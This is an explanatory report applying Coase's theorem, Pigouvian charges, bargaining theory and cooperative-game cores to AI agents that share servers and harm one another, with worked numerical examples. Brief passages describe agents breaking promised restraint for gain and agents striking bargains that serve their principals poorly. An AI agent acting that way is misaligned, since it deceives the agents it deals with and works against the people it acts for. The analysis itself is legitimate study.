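# Allocating permissions among interacting AI agents whose actions harm one another

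## What permissions and overlapping harms are

Allocating permissions among AI agents means deciding what each agent may do, and how much of it, when the agents share an environment and each one's actions can harm the others. An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that plans and carries out a series of actions for a person or organisation, called its principal. Economists have studied the same problem for about a century in cases involving factories, cattle and radio stations. One of their proposals is bargaining, in which each party starts with certain permissions and the parties trade them for payment until no further deal would help.

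A shared service is the clearest case. Several companies each run an agent that sends requests to the same server, which can answer only so many per second. An agent that sends more requests finishes its own job sooner but makes the others wait longer, and its owner pays nothing for the time the other companies lose. Their agents do the same, so the agents all delay one another even though none is attacking the others and each is doing what its principal wanted.

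*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes this for cloud computing, where tenants who hoard scarce graphics-processor memory leave one another waiting in queues. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, give the example of a team of agents that shares one pool of credits for an online service. The pool refills once a day, but no single agent has a reason to economise, so the credits run out well before the refill and every task stalls, including those of agents that used little. They argue that voluntary restraint does not help much, because an organisation whose agents hold back soon loses out to others whose agents do not.

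Those are worked examples, but *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) reports an experiment. Seven small language models competed, over runs of 500 rounds, for a resource that had room for one to six of them. Each model forecast the next round's demand from recent demand, and a programmed rule used the forecast to decide whether the model tried for the resource or held back. When there was room for only one, the most elaborate population, whose members adapted and formed groups, overloaded the resource 91.5% of the time. Johnson calculated that agents that chose at random, with odds matched to the capacity, would have overloaded a scarce resource least.

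One limitation of this result is that the models were of the GPT-2 generation, with at most a few hundred million parameters, though Johnson reports that GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did even worse in the same game. The scoring is a bigger limitation. In an overloaded round, the points went to the agents that had stayed away, so the game rewarded good guesses about the crowd and did not measure how much one agent's load harms another. The agents also could not make a deal. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) sets up a similar game, in which the agents do not communicate and know nothing of one another's strategies, so such games are evidence about what happens without a bargain.

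### Permission and protection

A permission is an authorisation for an agent to take an action, or to take it up to some level, without first getting another agent's consent. On the shared server, it might be a permission to send up to ten requests a second at any hour. System administrators often use the word for access, such as whether a program may read a file, where the answer is yes or no. For the harms at issue here, the amount and timing usually matter more. A permission can also cover an action that gives one agent an advantage over others. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which agents competed for a few cheap hours on graphics processors and could pay a fee to reorder the queue. The test was for whether some agents would use that option repeatedly to capture the cheap hours, leaving others with slower service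 or service they could not afford.

Most of the theory descends from an article by the economist Ronald Coase. *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) treats ownership as a set of permissions, in which a landowner has the right to carry out "a circumscribed list of actions". The cost of exercising a right is the loss that others suffer as a result. This led Coase to claim that harm is reciprocal, because restraining the party that does the damage harms that party in turn. He therefore thought that the usual question of how to restrain that party was the wrong one, and that the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm. He gave the case of a confectioner whose noisy machinery disturbed a doctor at work. Stopping the machines would let the doctor see more patients, but the confectioner would make fewer sweets.

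The same holds on the server. The operator, meaning the person or organisation that runs the environment, can either let one agent send ten requests a second, which adds those requests to the other agents' queue, or protect the queue, which denies the first agent its speed. The operator cannot avoid this choice by making no rules, because every agent then has permission to do whatever it can.

In *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, a history of the idea, Medema (2020) suggests that reciprocity may be the most controversial part of Coase's article. Reciprocity means that whichever party is restrained loses something, but it doesn't determine who is to blame. The argument also depends on counting the restrained party's loss. That is easy to accept when both agents have legitimate jobs, but hardly anyone would count the loss to an agent that an operator stops from flooding a server to bring it down.

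### Harms that nobody pays for

An externality is an effect of one agent's action on another that the first agent does not pay for. In this report, it is usually a harm. The English economist Pigou, in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), wrote of uncharged "disservices" to third parties, such as when rabbits from one man's game preserve overrun his neighbour's land. The word "externality" appeared only in the late 1950s, according to Medema, and Coase never used it because he believed it implied a need for state action. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper, 2025) applies the idea to learning agents, which maximise a reward and have no reason to take harm to others into account.

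Externalities are mutual when several agents each harm the others, as on the server, whereas the harm from rabbits and smoke goes mostly one way. Radio is an older example of mutual harm, since stations that broadcast on the same frequency spoil each other's reception. Coase first arrived at his argument about bargaining while studying how the American government handed out frequencies.

Harms overlap when several agents damage the same party; the joint damage can then differ from the sum of the separate damages. Coase's article gives an example, although he used it for another purpose. Cattle stray onto a farmer's field, where one steer destroys a ton of crops a year and two destroy three tons. If the two steers belong to different owners, it is not obvious whose fault the extra ton is. Similarly, a server that answers ten requests a second can take six from either of two agents without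 delay, but if both send six at once, the queue grows for as long as they continue. Overlap can also make the joint damage smaller than the sum, because a further flood of requests harms nobody once the server has crashed.

An efficient allocation is the set of permitted actions that makes total gains minus total harms as large as possible. It may not be the set with the least harm. Coase's aim was the optimum amount of smoke, which is seldom zero, and unused capacity on a server is a loss just as a queue is. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) examines underuse in a simulation of job processing, where each agent runs one client's jobs and, at every step, either sends the oldest job to one of two services or waits. Efficiency also doesn't determine how gains are divided, so an efficient allocation can give one agent nearly everything.

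Starting permissions determine what each agent may do before any bargaining. For example, every agent may be free to send as many requests as it likes, or none may send any without the others' consent. A side payment is a transfer of money, credits or reward from one agent to another in exchange for taking an action or refraining from one. A coalition is a group of agents that make an agreement among themselves, regardless of what other agents do.

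### A numerical example

The following numbers are an invention for illustration and describe no actual deployment. An agent that is active at level q gains 10q − q²/2. The first requests are its most urgent and bring almost 10 each, later ones bring less, and beyond q = 10 further activity makes it worse off. Each unit of its activity costs every other agent an amount h. An agent's payoff is therefore

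payoff = 10q − q²/2 − h × (the sum of the other agents' levels).

In an example with two agents and h = 4, each agent chooses q = 10, because it cannot control the harm it suffers and its own gain grows until 10 − q = 0. Each gains 50, loses 40 to the other's activity and ends with 10. Going from 9 to 10 gains an agent only 0.5 but harms the other by 4. Counting both the gain and the harm, more activity is worthwhile only until 10 − q = 4, that is, q = 6. If both agents choose q = 6, each gains 42, loses 24 and ends with 18.

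| Levels of the two agents | Payoff of agent A | Payoff of agent B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at 10 (no deal) | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Both at 6 (efficient) | 18 | 18 | 36 |
| Neither active | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A at 10, B at 6 | 26 | 2 | 28 |

In the last row, each agent does better by going back to 10 if the other keeps to 6, so knowing the efficient point is not enough to get the agents there.

The formula extends to any number of agents. If H is the harm that one unit of activity does to all the other agents together, then H = (n − 1)h with n agents. As long as H is below 10, the efficient level is 10 − H, and each agent loses H²/2 when they fail to reach it. With two agents, that loss is 8. Adding a third agent at the same h doubles H to 8 and quadruples the loss to 32 each. Left alone, every agent chooses 10 and ends with −30, while at q = 2 each would end with 2. The formula leaves out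 overlap, since each unit does the same harm h to each other agent however much the others are doing. To model a server near its limit, h would have to rise with the total load.

The example also assumes that harms and gains can be measured in the same currency, since it subtracts one agent's harm from another's gain. Side payments work only if the agents can also transfer that currency. Ng and colleagues make the assumption explicit by defining an agent's utility as the value of the outcome to the agent minus the payment it makes. Pigou noticed that some burdens do not come readily under "the measuring rod of money", but set the matter aside for his purposes.

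For software agents, the assumption means something different with each currency. Money goes to the principal, and it influences an agent only as far as the agent's instructions or training allow. Compute credits are closer to what an agent uses, but they are of little use to one whose job needs no more computing. Reward, the score a learning agent is trained to increase, is the easiest to transfer between agents in a simulation, at an exchange rate the designers choose. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) argue more generally that even if AI agents are optimisers, nobody can be sure what they are optimising, and recent work disputes that language models have stable preferences at all. Two agents might then strike a bargain that is efficient by their own measures but serves their principals poorly.

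### Limits, charges and bargains

An operator can move the two agents from 10 to 6 by setting limits, charging for the harm, or letting them bargain. A ban would leave each with 0, which is worse than having no rules. A limit of 6 would work, but the operator has to know how much the activity is worth to each agent and how much it harms the others, and has to enforce the limit. Huang and colleagues found that warnings and appeals to fairness often failed when nothing in the environment backed them up. Pigou's remedy was a tax. If the operator charges 4 per unit, each agent chooses 6 on its own, and the operator needs to know only the harm. Each agent also pays 24 and ends with −6, so the agents will dislike the tax unless the money is returned to them in amounts that do not depend on their activity. Under Coase's alternative, the agents agree on 6 themselves, with side payments where their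 situations differ, and the operator does not need to know the gains or the harms. Ng and colleagues describe a mixture, in which an authority issues a fixed number of permits and the agents trade them. Trade sets the price, but somebody still has to choose the number of permits, which should be 12 in this example.

Coase argued that the tax can fail even when the authority measures the damage perfectly. For example, a factory whose smoke does $100 of damage a year is taxed $100, so it runs a device that stops the smoke for $90 a year. If the neighbours could have avoided the damage for $40 a year by moving away or taking precautions, $50 a year is wasted. Similarly, an agent delayed by a queue on a server may be able to run its job at night with almost no loss, but a charge that falls only on the agents ahead of it gives it no reason to. Coase pointed out that the sufferers could be charged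 as well. A tax on the true loss of production would also work, but he could not imagine how anyone would collect the data on individual preferences that it requires. I think this would be the best argument for bargaining, except that the parties who hold the information may have reasons to misreport it.

 

It is therefore uncertain whether bargaining will produce the best deal. In the two-agent example, that deal is worth 16 in total, and the Coase theorem holds that with clear rights and costless bargaining the agents will reach it whoever holds the rights at the start. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) cites a version of this result for agents that are still learning what their actions are worth. With three or more agents, a deal that is best for all may still break up because some coalition can do better by itself. Bargaining also has costs, though Hadfield and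 Koh expect AI agents to reduce the frictions of trade considerably. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) notes that economists have speculated about a "Coasean Singularity", in which these costs fall so far that agents can make an efficient agreement for each case. The same paper treats the agents' promises as cheap talk, since an agent that its owner can start and terminate at will may have no lasting reputation to lose. An agent that promises 6 and then plays 10 collects 26 instead of 18, so without enforcement it has a reason to break its promise.

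## Bargaining between two agents

According to the Coase theorem, agents that can bargain freely end up with the efficient allocation (the efficiency claim), and they end up with the same allocation whoever held the permissions at the start (the invariance claim). Coase argued for both claims with an example of straying cattle. He assumed that the rancher and the farmer sell their goods in competitive markets, that striking a deal costs nothing, and that the law has already settled whether the rancher is liable, since otherwise neither side would know what rights it could sell.

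The economist George Stigler, not Coase, named this a theorem, in a 1966 textbook. Later writers have restated it in dozens of ways, many of which Medema finds inconsistent with one another. In Medema's own version, the efficiency claim requires rational agents and zero transaction costs. The invariance claim also requires that each agent's valuations not depend on its wealth, and that agents have enough wealth to pay as much as their valuations.

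Whether the efficiency claim holds depends on what counts as a transaction cost. If the term covers only the effort of meeting and drawing up a contract, the claim is false, because an agent can still bluff about what a deal is worth to it and lose the deal. Medema therefore includes the cost of information, so that without transaction costs each agent knows everything relevant about the other. Critics complain that this makes the theorem true by definition. Medema replies that every provable theorem is a tautology in that sense, and that the Coase theorem is useful as a benchmark. No actual bargain meets all its conditions, but knowing which condition a bargain violates helps explain why it fails.

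### When only one agent does harm

In the numerical example, suppose agent A's requests delay B but B's do not delay A. A's gain from q units of activity is still 10q − q²/2, and each unit causes B a loss of 4. B's gain from its own work is the same throughout, so it does not affect the comparison.

If A may act freely and there is no deal, it chooses q = 10, gains 50 and costs B 40. Going from 10 to 9 would cost A only 0.5 and save B 4, so B can offer 2 for that unit and both come out ahead. Each further reduction costs A more than the last. Going from 7 to 6 costs A 3.5, still less than the 4 that B saves, but going from 6 to 5 would cost A 4.5, more than B would pay, so the bargaining stops at 6. In total, going from 10 to 6 costs A 8 and saves B 16, so any payment from B to A between 8 and 16 leaves both better off.

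If B may forbid A's activity, A starts at 0 units and has to buy B's permission for each one. Each unit harms B by 4. The benefit to A falls from 9.5 for the first unit to 4.5 for the sixth and 3.5 for the seventh, so A buys six. Together, the six units are worth 42 to A and harm B by 24, so any payment from A to B between 24 and 42 leaves both better off.

| Starting permission | Result without a deal | Payment that both accept | Result at q = 6 if they split the gain equally |
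|---|---|---|---|
| A may act freely | A 50, B −40 | B pays A 8 to 16 | A 54, B −36 |
| B may forbid A's activity | A 0, B 0 | A pays B 24 to 42 | A 9, B 9 |

The level is 6 in both cases because at every step the agents compare A's gain from one more unit with B's loss from it, and neither amount depends on who has to pay. But the starting permission changes what each agent ends up with by 45 in this example, so agents have good reason to fight over starting permissions even when they are certain to agree on the level.

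The efficiency argument also works for other numbers. If an allocation doesn't give the largest possible total, some change would raise it, and the agent who gains from the change can compensate the other and still come out ahead. Costless bargaining therefore cannot end at that allocation if the agents always accept a deal that makes both better off, which is a strong assumption. Medema reports a complaint among game theorists that models of two cooperating parties include efficiency in the definition of a solution instead of deriving it.

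### When both agents do harm

If B's requests also harm A by 4 per unit, as in the original example, each agent can cut back in exchange for the other doing the same. When both go from 10 units to 6, each gives up 8 of its own gain but avoids 16 of harm, so neither needs to pay the other. If each may instead forbid the other's activity, both start at 0 and reach the same result by each allowing the other 6 units in exchange for 6 of its own. In this symmetric case, the starting permissions don't affect the division as long as both agents have the same ones, but the deal still needs enforcement.

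Side payments become useful when the harms differ. Suppose a unit of A's activity reduces B's payoff by 4, but a unit of B's reduces A's by only 2. The efficient levels are then 6 for A and 8 for B. Without a deal, A ends with 30 and B with 10. At the efficient levels, A would end with 26 and B with 24, so A would need a payment of at least 4 to agree, and B would pay up to 14. If the operator has provided no means of payment, the agents can still agree to limit their activity. If both limit it to 7, A ends with 31.5 and B with 17.5. Both prefer this to no deal, but the total is 49 instead of 50.

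### When wealth changes the outcome

These calculations assume that each unit of A's activity harms B by 4 whether B is rich or poor, and the invariance claim depends on this assumption. If B instead cares more about delay when it has more to spend, it might value each unit of relief at 4 when it has to pay A to hold back, but at 5 when it has the right to forbid the activity and can expect A to pay for permission. The agents then agree on 6 units if A may act freely and 5 if B may forbid the activity. In both cases they have made every deal that helps them both, so the efficiency claim still holds, but the allocations differ.

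Economists usually rule this out by assuming quasi-linear utility, meaning that an agent's utility is the value it places on the outcome, plus any money it receives or minus any it pays. The agents that Ng and colleagues describe have such utilities. Coase later wrote that the effects of income would normally be small enough to neglect. Medema objects that a theorem can't rest on what is "normally" true. The assumption may still be good enough for two agents bargaining over a few requests per second.

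A small budget can also change the outcome. Coming down from 10 to q costs A (10 − q)²/2, so if A may act freely and B has only 5 credits, B can pay A to come down only to about 6.8. With costless bargaining, B could borrow the rest, since the deal saves it more than it pays, but only if the saving comes in credits. If the harm to B's principal is lost time, the deal gives B no credits to repay the loan. An agent with a fixed allowance from its principal could easily run into this limit, and the outcome would then depend on who held the permission at the start.

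### How the agents divide the gain

When A may act freely, every payment between 8 and 16 supports the same level of activity, so efficiency does not determine which payment the agents will choose. In bargaining theory, the choice depends mainly on what each agent gets if the talks fail and how much each loses by delay.

John Nash proposed in 1950 that bargainers choose the division that maximises the product of their gains, measured from what each would have without a deal. For a payment p, A gains p − 8 and B gains 16 − p, and the product (p − 8)(16 − p) is largest at p = 12. Nash's solution splits the gain equally whenever the agents can freely transfer a currency that both value equally. The agents can still end up with unequal totals, as they do here, where A has 54 and B has −36.

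Either agent can improve its share by changing what would happen without a deal. If B could move its job to another server at a cost of 35, it would pay at most 11 for A's restraint, and the payment in Nash's solution would fall from 12 to 9.5. A could threaten to go up to 15 by sending requests it does not need. Carrying out the threat would cost A 12.5 and B another 20, and if B believed it, the payment would rise to 15.75. The agents would still settle on 6. Economists argued for years over whether such extortion refutes the Coase theorem. As Medema explains, it harms efficiency only if the parties use up resources in making their threats, and Coase had excluded such spending in a 1959 article.

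Delay is central to a model that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982. The agents take turns making offers, and after each refusal the gain is worth less to them. If a round of delay leaves the agent that offers first with a fraction δ₁ of the value, and the other agent with δ₂, then the first offer gives its maker the share

(1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂),

and the other agent accepts at once. Suppose that A makes the first offer, that it keeps 90% of the value after a round of delay, and that B keeps 80%. A's share is 0.2/0.28, or about 71% of the gain of 8, and B pays about 13.7. Software agents might exchange offers within milliseconds. Such short rounds remove nearly all the advantage of going first, but not the advantage of patience. An agent whose job loses value twice as fast as the other's still gets only about a third of the gain, so one with a close deadline should expect to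 pay for it.

### Experiments with people

Early experiments strongly supported the efficiency claim. In *The Coase Theorem* (1982), Hoffman and Spitzer had people bargain over outcomes that paid them different amounts. They tested larger groups in *Experimental Tests of the Coase Theorem with Large Bargaining Groups* (1986). In some sessions everyone knew all the payoffs, while in others people knew only their own unless someone chose to reveal more. Medema puts the share of efficient bargains at about 95% when everyone knew the payoffs, and he reports no enormous drop when they did not. Groups of up to 38 people did roughly as well as pairs. In a later experiment by Coursey, Hoffman and Spitzer, the loser had to hold a foul-tasting liquid in the mouth for 20 seconds, and participants still chose the efficient outcome in 38 of 40 trials.

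Participants tended to split the money evenly, even when one of them held a right that should have brought in more. They largely stopped doing this when the experimenters explained what the right meant or let them feel that they had earned it. A sense of fairness may therefore have helped them agree, in which case the 95% figure is weaker evidence about bargainers who want as much as they can get. The figure is also near the top of the range of results. *Bargaining in the Absence of Property Rights* (Bar-Gill and Engel, 2015) cites a review of 2,052 bargaining pairs in which 31% reached an inefficient outcome, although some of the experiments deliberately made bargaining costly.

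The best-known evidence against the invariance claim is an experiment with coffee mugs. In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) gave mugs at random to half of the participants and then opened a market. Given the random assignment, about half the mugs should have been sold to participants who valued them more. Far fewer were, even after participants had opportunities to learn. The owners asked for much more than the others would pay, a pattern known as the endowment effect.

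The comparison with tokens makes this result persuasive. In one series of markets that Kahneman and colleagues ran with economics students at Cornell, the first three rounds used tokens with a cash value that the experimenters set for each student. The students traded tokens as often as predicted. The effort or expense of trading therefore cannot explain why they traded mugs less often than predicted, so the cause must lie in how people valued something they owned. If people treat a permission like a mug, it will tend to stay with whoever gets it first.

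Other economists have disputed how general the effect is. Plott and Zeiler attributed it to participants' misunderstandings of the task, but a later review of many studies, cited by Medema, found that the gap between asking and offering prices is real. The gap is largest for goods that people do not ordinarily buy and sell, such as clean air or safety, and it shrinks with experience. Permission to delay another agent's work is not an ordinary good either, which could make the gap large, but frequent trading could give agents the experience to reduce it.

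Outside the laboratory, people often do not bargain. Medema describes a study by the legal scholar Farnsworth of 20 nuisance disputes in which bargaining looked easy and a court had awarded the right to one side. The lawyers reported that none of the parties had tried to bargain afterwards, and blamed bad feeling and an unwillingness to trade such rights for cash. The judge and economist Richard Posner objected that the courts may have given the rights to whoever valued them more, which would leave nothing to trade. But the lawyers also expected no bargaining if the court had ruled the other way, which Posner's objection does not explain. Ranchers and farmers in Shasta County, California, did settle their disputes over stray cattle, much as in Coase's example, but the legal scholar Ellickson found that they relied on local custom and ignored the law.

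### Bargaining when nobody's permission is protected

Coase thought that bargaining had to start from settled rights. Bar-Gill and Engel tested whether enforceable contracts could be enough without such rights. They put students in pairs and gave each student 40 units of experimental money. Each pair bargained over a good that was worth 30 units to one student and nothing to the other. The student who had no use for the good could make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. In the standard version, that student owned the good and could sell it. In the second, the student who valued the good held it, but the other could take it unless they signed a contract. In the third, the good was destroyed unless they agreed.

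Each version had 36 pairs of students. They refused 8 offers in the standard version and 8 when taking was possible. When the good would otherwise be destroyed, they refused 5 of the 33 offers that would have left it with the student who valued it. The average price was 21, 20 and 19 in the three versions. A purely selfish bargainer would have asked for almost 30, but students were very likely to refuse anything above 20. The share of successful deals fell from 78% to 64% when the taking was called "stealing", but the difference was not statistically significant. Making students work for the good first also had little effect, except in one comparison, where deals were somewhat rarer when taking was possible.

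Bar-Gill and Engel conclude that contracts alone work as well as property rights between two parties. Their experiment was too small to establish this, since it could reliably detect only a fairly large difference. The threat to take the good was also unusual, because the taker gained nothing by carrying it out. If an offer was refused, the taker could avoid waste by leaving the good where it was. On a shared server, by contrast, an agent that fails to reach a deal usually gains by going ahead with the harmful action.

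The result suggests that two agents can bargain before an operator has decided who may do what, so long as the operator enforces their agreement. But the students knew exactly what position they were in, so the result does not cover unclear permissions. Suppose that A is sure it may act freely and B is sure it may forbid A's activity. Without a deal, A expects 50 and B expects 0, but the best deal is worth only 18 in total, so no payment will satisfy both. If both instead think the operator is equally likely to rule either way, A expects 25 and B expects −20, and the best deal would leave them 13 better off in total. This may be why two experiments that Medema cites found that uncertainty about rights tended to help people reach efficient outcomes. Unclear permissions do harm when each agent is confident of a different answer, which could easily happen if each has only its own principal's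 instructions to go by.

A contract also binds only the agents that sign it. An agent with a protected permission has a claim against everyone on the server, while an agent without one needs a separate promise from every agent that could interfere, including any that arrive later. Bar-Gill and Engel left larger groups to future experiments.

### How far the evidence applies to software agents

Every participant in these experiments was human. A program that maximises an assigned number of credits is much like the people who traded tokens, so there is no obvious reason for it to overvalue a permission just because it already holds one. It would also accept an offer that left it with 1 credit out of 30, which most of Bar-Gill and Engel's students would have refused. Two such programs might accept more of each other's offers than people do, and might divide the credits much less equally.

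Language-model agents' bargaining is harder to predict. Bar-Gill and Engel point out that an experimenter can assign the value of a good but not the participants' behavioural traits. Similarly, a principal can write a table of payoffs into a model's instructions, but training on human writing may have given the model a tendency towards fairness or against trading. Only experiments with that model can establish whether it did. The human experiments also specified the payoffs in advance, whereas an agent that is still learning may not yet have an accurate estimate of a permission's value.

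Agents without a sense of fairness do not necessarily bargain better than people. The legal economist Robert Cooter argued that the case for rational parties never agreeing on how to divide a gain is about as strong as the case for the Coase theorem. People often avoid this impasse by splitting the difference. Two programs that each hold out for 15 of the 16 that B would save will not reach a deal, even though both know that 6 is the best level. An operator could give them a rule for dividing the gain, such as an equal split, but the rule would work only if they reported the gain honestly.

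## Three or more agents: when every deal can be broken up

If two agents fail to agree, each falls back on what it can get alone. With three agents, any two can also make an agreement that leaves out the third.

Cooperative game theory starts by listing what each coalition of agents could secure through an agreement among its own members. The core is the set of divisions of the total gain that no coalition can improve on by making its own agreement. If the core is empty, then whatever deal the agents make, even an efficient one, some coalition can do better by breaking away.

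### A test for three agents

Let v(AB) be the most that agents A and B can secure by an agreement between themselves, and v(ABC) the most that all three can secure together. If a deal gives the agents a, b and c, no pair has a reason to leave as long as

a + b ≥ v(AB), a + c ≥ v(AC) and b + c ≥ v(BC).

Each agent appears in two of these conditions, so adding them up gives 2(a + b + c) on the left. The agents cannot share out more than v(ABC), so a division can satisfy all three conditions only if

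v(AB) + v(AC) + v(BC) ≤ 2 × v(ABC).

Guzzini and Palestrini (2009) derive the test this way in *The empty core in the Coase theorem*. Robson (2012) shows in *Transaction Costs can Encourage Coasean Bargaining* that passing the test also guarantees that a stable deal exists, provided the three agents can do at least as well together as in any split into smaller groups.

Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley proved in the 1960s that a test of this kind works for any number of agents. The lecture notes *Cooperative Games* explain the test in terms of time. Each agent divides one unit of time among the coalitions it belongs to, and each coalition earns its value in proportion to the time its members give it. With three agents, each can spend half its time with one partner and half with the other. If the three part-time pairs would earn more than the whole group working full-time, the core is empty.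 The calculation grows quickly with the number of agents, since ten agents can form 1,022 coalitions smaller than the whole group.

### Two factories and a laundry

The economists Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen published an example in 1981 that fails the test. Two factories, A and B, send smoke over a laundry, C, and may do so freely. In thousands of dollars per period, A earns 3 alone and B earns 8, but they would earn 15 if they merged. The laundry would earn 40 in clean air. Smoke from A alone costs it 4, smoke from B alone costs it 9, and smoke from both costs it 16, so the harms overlap and do more damage together than the sum of 13. (Robson's text gives the 4 and the 9 the other way round, but the values of the coalitions fit only this order.)

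| Coalition | What its members do | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | Runs its factory | 3 |
| B alone | Runs its factory | 8 |
| C alone | Works in the smoke of both | 24 |
| A and B | Merge and run | 15 |
| A and C | A closes, B's smoke remains | 31 |
| B and C | B closes, A's smoke remains | 36 |
| All three | Both factories close | 40 |

Closing both factories is efficient, because even if they merged they would earn only 15 while doing 16 of damage. The laundry could pay them to close. But the pairs' values add up to 82, more than twice the three-way total of 40, so the core is empty: whatever the laundry pays, some pair could earn more by making its own deal.

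In *The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core*, his reply to Aivazian and Callen from the same year, Coase worked through the offers that would follow. The three start with a deal worth 40, of which B and C together receive 35.25. B and C could get 36 without A, so they leave and split the extra 0.75 equally. A now has only 3 and makes C a better offer, and so on.

| Agreement in force | A | B | C | Total |
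|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 4.75 | 9.75 | 25.50 | 40 |
| B and C | 3.00 | 10.12 | 25.88 | 39 |
| A and C | 4.06 | 8.00 | 26.94 | 39 |
| A and B | 5.53 | 9.47 | 24.00 | 39 |

At the end of this round, B and C together have 33.47 but could again have 36, so the cycle can start over. At least one factory is now running at every step, which is why the total has dropped to 39.

The deal becomes stable if the merged factories would earn 12 instead of 15. The pairs' values then add up to 79, and a division such as 3.5 for A, 8.5 for B and 28 for C gives no pair a reason to leave. A and C together get 40 − 9, and B and C together get 40 − 4, so the pairs' values stay within the test's limit of 80 as long as the merger earns no more than 13, the sum of the separate harms. Closing both factories is efficient whenever the merger earns less than 16, the joint harm. The efficient deal is therefore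 unstable when the merger earns between 13 and 16. This range exists only because the joint harm is greater than the sum of the separate harms. If the harms simply added up, any merger that earned enough to break up the deal would also earn enough to outweigh the harm from the smoke.

The merger is also necessary for the core to be empty. Without it, A and B would earn 11 together, which is less than 13. Gonzalez and Marciano (2017), in *De nouveaux éclairages sur le théorème de Coase*, credit Jean Magnan de Bornier with showing that the core in this example is never empty if the polluters cannot merge. Both conditions could hold on a shared server. Two agents might save work by sharing results, and their combined load might push the server past its limit even if neither load would alone.

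The outcome also depends on the starting permissions. Suppose the factories need the laundry's consent to emit any smoke. They can then secure nothing without the laundry, whether alone or together. The laundry can secure 40, either alone or with one or both factories. The pairs' values are 0, 40 and 40, which just pass the test, and the core contains a single division, with 0 for A, 0 for B and 40 for C. The factories could offer at most 15 for permission to do damage of 16, so the laundry refuses.

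Both factories ought to close under either rule, but that outcome is stable only under the consent rule. With two agents, the starting permission affected who paid whom but not the level of activity. With three, it can determine whether a lasting agreement exists, even though bargaining costs nothing and everyone knows all the values.

### Whether contracts can stop the cycle

Coase accepted the arithmetic but disputed the conclusion. He continued the cycle for six rounds and found that the averages settled at about 4.33 for A, 9.33 for B and 25.33 for C, all less than the original three-way deal gave them. Other rules for splitting the gains, or another order of offers, would give different averages, but their total would still be 39, so some division of the 40 would always be better for everyone. Agents that looked ahead might therefore stay in the deal.

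The core doesn't account for this reasoning, because it depends only on whether a coalition can improve on the current deal, not on what the others will do next. How much foresight helps depends on how quickly the others respond. When B leaves with C, it gains 0.375 per period until A makes C a better offer, and then B drops to 8. If software agents renegotiate within milliseconds, B loses the gain almost immediately, so leaving is less tempting than it would be if each agreement lasted a week.

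Coase did not insist on this argument and relied more on penalties. He pointed out that the contracts in the example are peculiar because the parties can break them at will. Suppose instead that A and B must each pay the laundry, C, 10 per period if they start up again, and that C must pay 20 to any factory it leaves out of a two-party deal. Restarting together would earn A and B 15 but cost them 20. A separate deal between B and C would gain them 0.75 but cost C 20. Nobody then has a reason to leave, and Coase saw no reason for the three to object to the penalties, since they all prefer a joint 40 to endless renegotiation.

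Penalties protect an agreement only after the agents have signed it. Guzzini and Palestrini quote Aivazian and Callen's 2003 answer that, when the core is empty, any initial agreement already gives some agent or pair less than it could get elsewhere. The same cycle of offers could then occur before anyone signs.

Contracts between pairs can avoid this if they too are binding. Suppose A and B sign first, for 15 together, and neither can leave without the other's consent. The laundry has 24, so the total is 39. It can now negotiate with the two factories as one party. Closing both factories would add 1, and any split of that 1 benefits everyone. According to Guzzini and Palestrini, the economist Peter Bernholz had already shown that binding contracts end the cycle. But such contracts give every agent a reason to rush into the first pair, because the last to sign can bargain only over what remains.

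Guzzini and Palestrini assume that agents can break contracts but that each breach makes the next agreement more expensive, because potential partners learn that the agent is unreliable. If this cost is high enough, the three-way deal is stable once the agents reach it, though nothing ensures that they will. Their argument applies only to agents with a lasting identity and a visible record, which software agents may lack.

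### Bargaining costs and how often deals are unstable

Coase ended his reply by objecting to the detailed study of costless bargaining, which he compared to divination from the entrails of a goose. Real bargaining has costs, which might stop the cycle. Aivazian and Callen argued in 2003 that costs make an empty core more likely, whereas Robson argues that suitable costs can always restore a stable deal. They disagree because they assume different costs.

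Suppose that an agreement between two agents costs s, and one among three costs t. The left side of the test then falls by 3s and the right side by 2t, so costs help when a three-party agreement costs less than 1.5 times as much as a two-party one. Aivazian and Callen assumed that an agreement among m agents costs mᵏ, with k above 1. A three-party agreement then costs more than 1.5 times as much as a two-party one, so costs make matters worse. Guzzini and Palestrini add that costs have no effect on the test when k is 1 and help when k is below 1.

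Robson chose costs of 2⅔ for each pair and 3 for all three. The pairs' values fall to 12⅓, 28⅓ and 33⅓, which add up to 74, and the value of all three falls to 37, which is half of that, so the core is no longer empty. But the costs use up 3 of the 5 that the three could have gained over the 35 they earn without any agreement. They end with 37, less than the 39 they share in Coase's endless cycle.

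A fee on two-party deals alone would be cheaper. A fee of ⅔ per deal lowers the pairs' total value to 80, which makes the three-way deal stable, so nobody makes a two-party deal or pays the fee. In game theory, the "least core" is the set of divisions that are stable under the smallest such fee, and software such as shapiq can compute it. An operator could charge this fee if it knew the value of every coalition, but then it might not need the agents to bargain.

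Either assumption about costs could fit software agents. If agents fill in a standard contract and register it with the operator, adding a third signature costs little more, and costs help. If every agent must negotiate separately with every other, costs hurt, because going from two agents to three raises the number of negotiations from one to three.

Robson also asked how often the core is empty when bargaining is free. He subtracted what each agent gets alone, so that only the gains from agreement remain. In the factory example, all three together gain 5 and each pair can gain 4, or 80% of that. A stable deal exists only if the three pairs' shares add up to no more than 200%, but here they add up to 240%. If each share is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100%, independently of the others, the total exceeds 200% in one case out of six. Robson concludes that a stable deal exists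 in five-sixths of three-party cases.

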